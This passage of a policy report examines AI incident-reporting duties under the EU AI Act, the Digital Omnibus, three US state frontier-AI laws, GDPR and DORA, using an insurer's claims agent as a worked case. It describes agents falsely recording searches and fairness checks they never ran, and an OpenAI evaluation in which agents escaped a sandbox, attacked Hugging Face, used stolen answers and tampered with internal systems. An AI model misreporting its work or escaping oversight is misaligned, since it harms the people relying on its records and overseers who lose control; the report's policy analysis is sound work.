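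- the tasks the model is meant for and the acceptable-use policy
- its release date, versions, size and licence
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, where applicable.

An engineer could use this list to connect the claims agent, but not to fill in much of the risk register, because the annex doesn't require dangerous-capability results, changes to safeguards or a history of incidents. The insurer might learn more by relying on the general phrase about limitations. Developers that sign the Code's transparency chapter agree to answer a downstream provider's request for necessary further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. A model's tendency to record searches it never ran is arguably a limitation, so the insurer could ask whether Anthropic knows of any such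 tendency.

If the insurer instead bought a finished claims tool, the software company that built it would have the right to this documentation, and the insurer would have to get the information through its contract with that company.

### High-risk systems and what the Omnibus moved

Deployers have their own reporting duties only for high-risk systems. Article 26(5) requires them to monitor these systems and, if they identify a serious incident, to immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. The Act comes closest to requiring reports of warning signs in a second duty, which applies even if nobody has been hurt yet. If using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authority.

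Under Article 73, the system's provider has the main duty to report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a provider can send an incomplete report first. The provider must report immediately once a causal link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely. A deployer that can't reach the provider must follow Article 73 itself.

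In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include some decisions about jobs, credit and insurance, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The delay also applies to the deployer's duty to report under Article 26, which is in those sections.

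Article 73, which is in Chapter IX, still applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, has no later date for it. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't yet apply. The most natural reading is that the duty formally applies but will have practical effect only from December 2027. A provider that wanted certainty before then would need to ask its national authority.

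The rules will apply to a system already in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore deploy an agent in November 2027 and have no obligations under these rules for years. The Act doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, although a new model changed the behaviour of the insurer's agent more than anything else did.

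Under the Omnibus, a company that develops both the model and the high-risk system will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This does not apply to certain systems that financial institutions provide.

### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes frontier developers report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that all three define the term identically. It covers four kinds of event:

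- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
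|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties later |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office under the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after the facts support a reasonable belief |
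| Duty on deployers | None | None | None |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Illinois also requires independent audits. Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the audits and the framework rules among the duties that start later. Penalties are modest for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

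A report needs very little detail. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the required contents as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. None of the laws requires the developer to warn its customers. California exempts individual reports from public records requests and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, so the insurer might read a year later that a developer had lost control of a model, without learning which developer or model was involved.

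A deployer may report voluntarily. All three laws provide a channel for the public, as IRMI describes for New York, and nothing obvious stops a company from using it. But the channel is for critical safety incidents, and the sender has to explain why the event qualifies, which the insurer couldn't honestly do for its false notes. An insurer in New York would have another reason to hesitate, because the Department of Financial Services also supervises insurers and might respond by asking about the company's own controls.

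### Does the deception category cover Hugging Face?

The Hugging Face break-in is the best test so far of these definitions. Only California's law was in force in July 2026. If it applied, OpenAI had 15 days from finding the evidence, until 4 August, to report. Nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category within days of OpenAI's announcement and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

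| What the law requires | Reasons to think the case qualifies | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer, to subvert its controls or monitoring | The agents got past restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers | They may just have used every available means, without hiding anything |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking skill on set tasks, and had not planned for an attack on a real company | The agents were in a hacking test with safety filters switched off |
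| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents found an unknown flaw, escaped and attacked a real company without instructions | Little financial harm, no injuries, and a long way from mass casualties |

Deception requires concealment, so getting past a control isn't enough. Later accounts somewhat strengthen this part of the case, since agents also used an improvised message board and tampered with OpenAI's internal systems. But tampering can be done openly, and a lawyer for OpenAI could point out that staff saw the message board in May.

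The exclusion for evaluations seems the easiest part to satisfy. It makes sense for tests like those in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, because a developer that asks for deception and gets it has learned roughly what it set out to learn. In the cyber evaluation, OpenAI asked for exploits, but the result was an intrusion into another company's systems.

Arnold and Llerena think the requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Almost any gain in capability raises that risk a little, and the law doesn't specify how much is material. One could also reasonably argue that the requirement is met when a model escapes a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and breaks into a well-defended company, because the model has demonstrated several of the steps a catastrophic attack would need. Since both views are reasonable, a company could decide in good faith not to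 report.

Under these laws, whether a developer has to report also depends on whether its model was deceptive and how much risk this implies, which the developer often needs an investigation to learn. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information in the first place.

### Rules that apply through the harm

Older laws can still require a report of an AI event because of its effects, even though they don't mention scheming or dangerous capabilities. They also bind deployers directly, which the new AI laws mostly don't.

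Data protection law is the widest of these reporting laws. If the claims agent emails 2,000 medical files to the wrong address, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires the insurer to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to extend this limit to 96 hours. The insurer must also tell the policyholders if the risk to them is high. In California, it must notify affected residents, and also the attorney general if there are more than 500 of them. Both laws require the same notices whether an agent leaked the files in pursuit of a hidden goal or a clerk mistyped an address.

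Cybersecurity rules also set deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies listed on US stock markets have four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it is material to investors. Insurers licensed in New York have 72 hours to report certain incidents, including some at their suppliers, to the Department of Financial Services.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and insurers to report major technology incidents. An incident is major if it exceeds set thresholds for such things as customers affected, length of disruption, data loss and cost. An insurer must also keep a register of its technology contracts and make sure they require suppliers to help with incidents, which strengthens its case for asking a cloud reseller for a named contact. Because DORA already covers so much, financial firms will have to file an extra report under Article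 73 of the EU AI Act only for incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

All of these rules apply only when an incident has some effect, such as exposed data, a disrupted service or a financial loss. If the insurer's coding agent tries to reach a supplier's server and the firewall blocks it, no data has leaked and no service has stopped, so the insurer normally has nothing to report. Even when an incident is reportable, the regulator's form may have no place for the most important fact, such as that nobody had told the agent to send the files. A data breach notice covers how many files were exposed and what the firm has done about it, but it need not include that fact or the model version. The notice also goes to a privacy regulator, which has no reason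 to pass it to the developer.

### The insurer's case under EU and California law

Suppose the insurer also sells policies in Ireland and runs the same agent there, so both sets of rules apply. It built the agent itself on Claude, which makes it both provider and deployer under the AI Act.

The agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III covers AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not for paying roof damage claims. Articles 26(5) and 73 would therefore not apply to the false notes even after December 2027. Anthropic must report serious incidents with Claude, but $14,400 is hardly serious harm to property, and it is far below DORA's cost threshold of €100,000.

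The false notes don't meet California's deception test, because the law covers a model that deceives its *developer* and this agent deceived the insurer. A model could deceive all of its business customers without meeting that part of the definition.

| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 23 false notes, $14,400 lost | No report due | No report due |
| Agent emails 2,000 medical files to a stranger | Insurer tells residents and the attorney general | Insurer tells the data protection authority, and the financial regulator if the incident is major |
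| Coding agent breaks into a hospital's network unprompted, and a patient dies | Anthropic probably reports a loss of control within 15 days | Anthropic reports within 5 days for the breach and 10 for the death |
| Firewall blocks the same break-in | No report due | No report due |

In the hospital case, Anthropic's deadlines start only when it discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. The insurer holds the action log that would prove the model's involvement, and neither law clearly requires the insurer to hand it over, though a court might later. Contracts and the insurer's own plan therefore have to require disclosure, which is why the plan gives the insurer one hour to tell the developer about harm outside the company.

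Even Anthropic might have no duty to report in California if a criminal had hijacked the agent through hidden instructions and caused the same death. It is unclear whether anyone would have "lost control" of the model in the law's sense, because the model would have been following instructions, and one death is too few to count as a catastrophe. The hospital would face the same attack, but possibly nobody would have to report it as an AI incident.

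The result changes most if the insurer uses the agent to price health policies. Suppose the insurer puts a new system into service in January 2028. The system records a fairness check that it never ran and charges disabled customers more. This would probably be a serious incident involving fundamental rights. If the insurer were the system's provider, it would have to report the incident to the national authority within 15 days. If it had bought the system, it would have to inform the seller at once, and then the authority. Some deployers of high-risk systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them and report the results to the authority. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

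So the same false record is reportable in one product but not in another, because the Act's purpose for high-risk systems is to protect the people they make decisions about. The Act is much less suited to finding out whether a model has started to falsify records.

### The case for wider reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei et al., 2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries to draw lessons for AI in the United States. When it was written, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, and proposals for new systems often conflicted. The study compares systems by their goal, who sends and receives reports, how much harm triggers a report, whether reporting is compulsory, whether it is anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

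The study concludes that different designs suit different goals, so copying one industry's system wholesale would be a mistake. A regulator that can issue fines is well suited to receive compulsory reports of serious harm, but people may be reluctant to tell it about their near-misses. In US aviation, aircraft operators must notify accident investigators of crashes, while pilots can send confidential reports of near-misses to NASA, which cannot punish them. The AI laws make reports of serious harm compulsory but provide very little for confidential, non-punitive reporting of near-misses.

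Arnold and Llerena would widen compulsory reporting and base it on how much governments and the public would learn from an event. Their examples are unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security, with or without harm. They would also cover models that developers use only internally, which tend to be the most capable and may have the fewest safeguards. Under these rules, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face incident, and probably the RubyGems one if the researchers were right.

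The most obvious objection to required reporting is the burden, which grouping cases by pattern would reduce, as it would for a clearinghouse. Arnold and Llerena also propose periodic reports for most events, and a brief notice with details later when a quick report would interfere with the response. That seems sensible, since engineers trying to stop an agent shouldn't have to write a full report at the same time.

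Confidentiality is harder to settle because a report could help attackers or competitors if it is shared, but protects nobody if it stays in a state office. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict sharing what developers disclose about internal use, even though the federal government is usually better placed to act on national security threats. The part of a report that is useful to deployers is usually small and safe to publish, such as the fact that a certain model version sometimes records checks as done when it hasn't run them.

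The most serious objection is that reporting could discourage testing. If one developer runs 1,000 tests and finds ten escapes, and another runs 100 and finds one, a public count makes the more careful company look ten times worse, although the rate is the same. The second company could improve its record by not testing. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. The minimum requirements matter more, because anonymity makes finding a problem less embarrassing but doesn't give companies a reason to look for one. Legal fears can also discourage testing. The Commission has said that a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal points out, but this may not reassure a company that expects a lawsuit in the United States.

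These objections are weaker for developers than for deployers. There are few developers, they already investigate such events, and they can tell an unusual case from a common one. Requiring 10,000 deployers to report every strange log entry would mostly produce uninformative reports, and firms could avoid the duty by keeping fewer logs. Letting deployers voluntarily report near-misses through the existing public channels would be far less burdensome. The state's form has no suitable category for a blocked break-in, even when the deployer has a good log of it.
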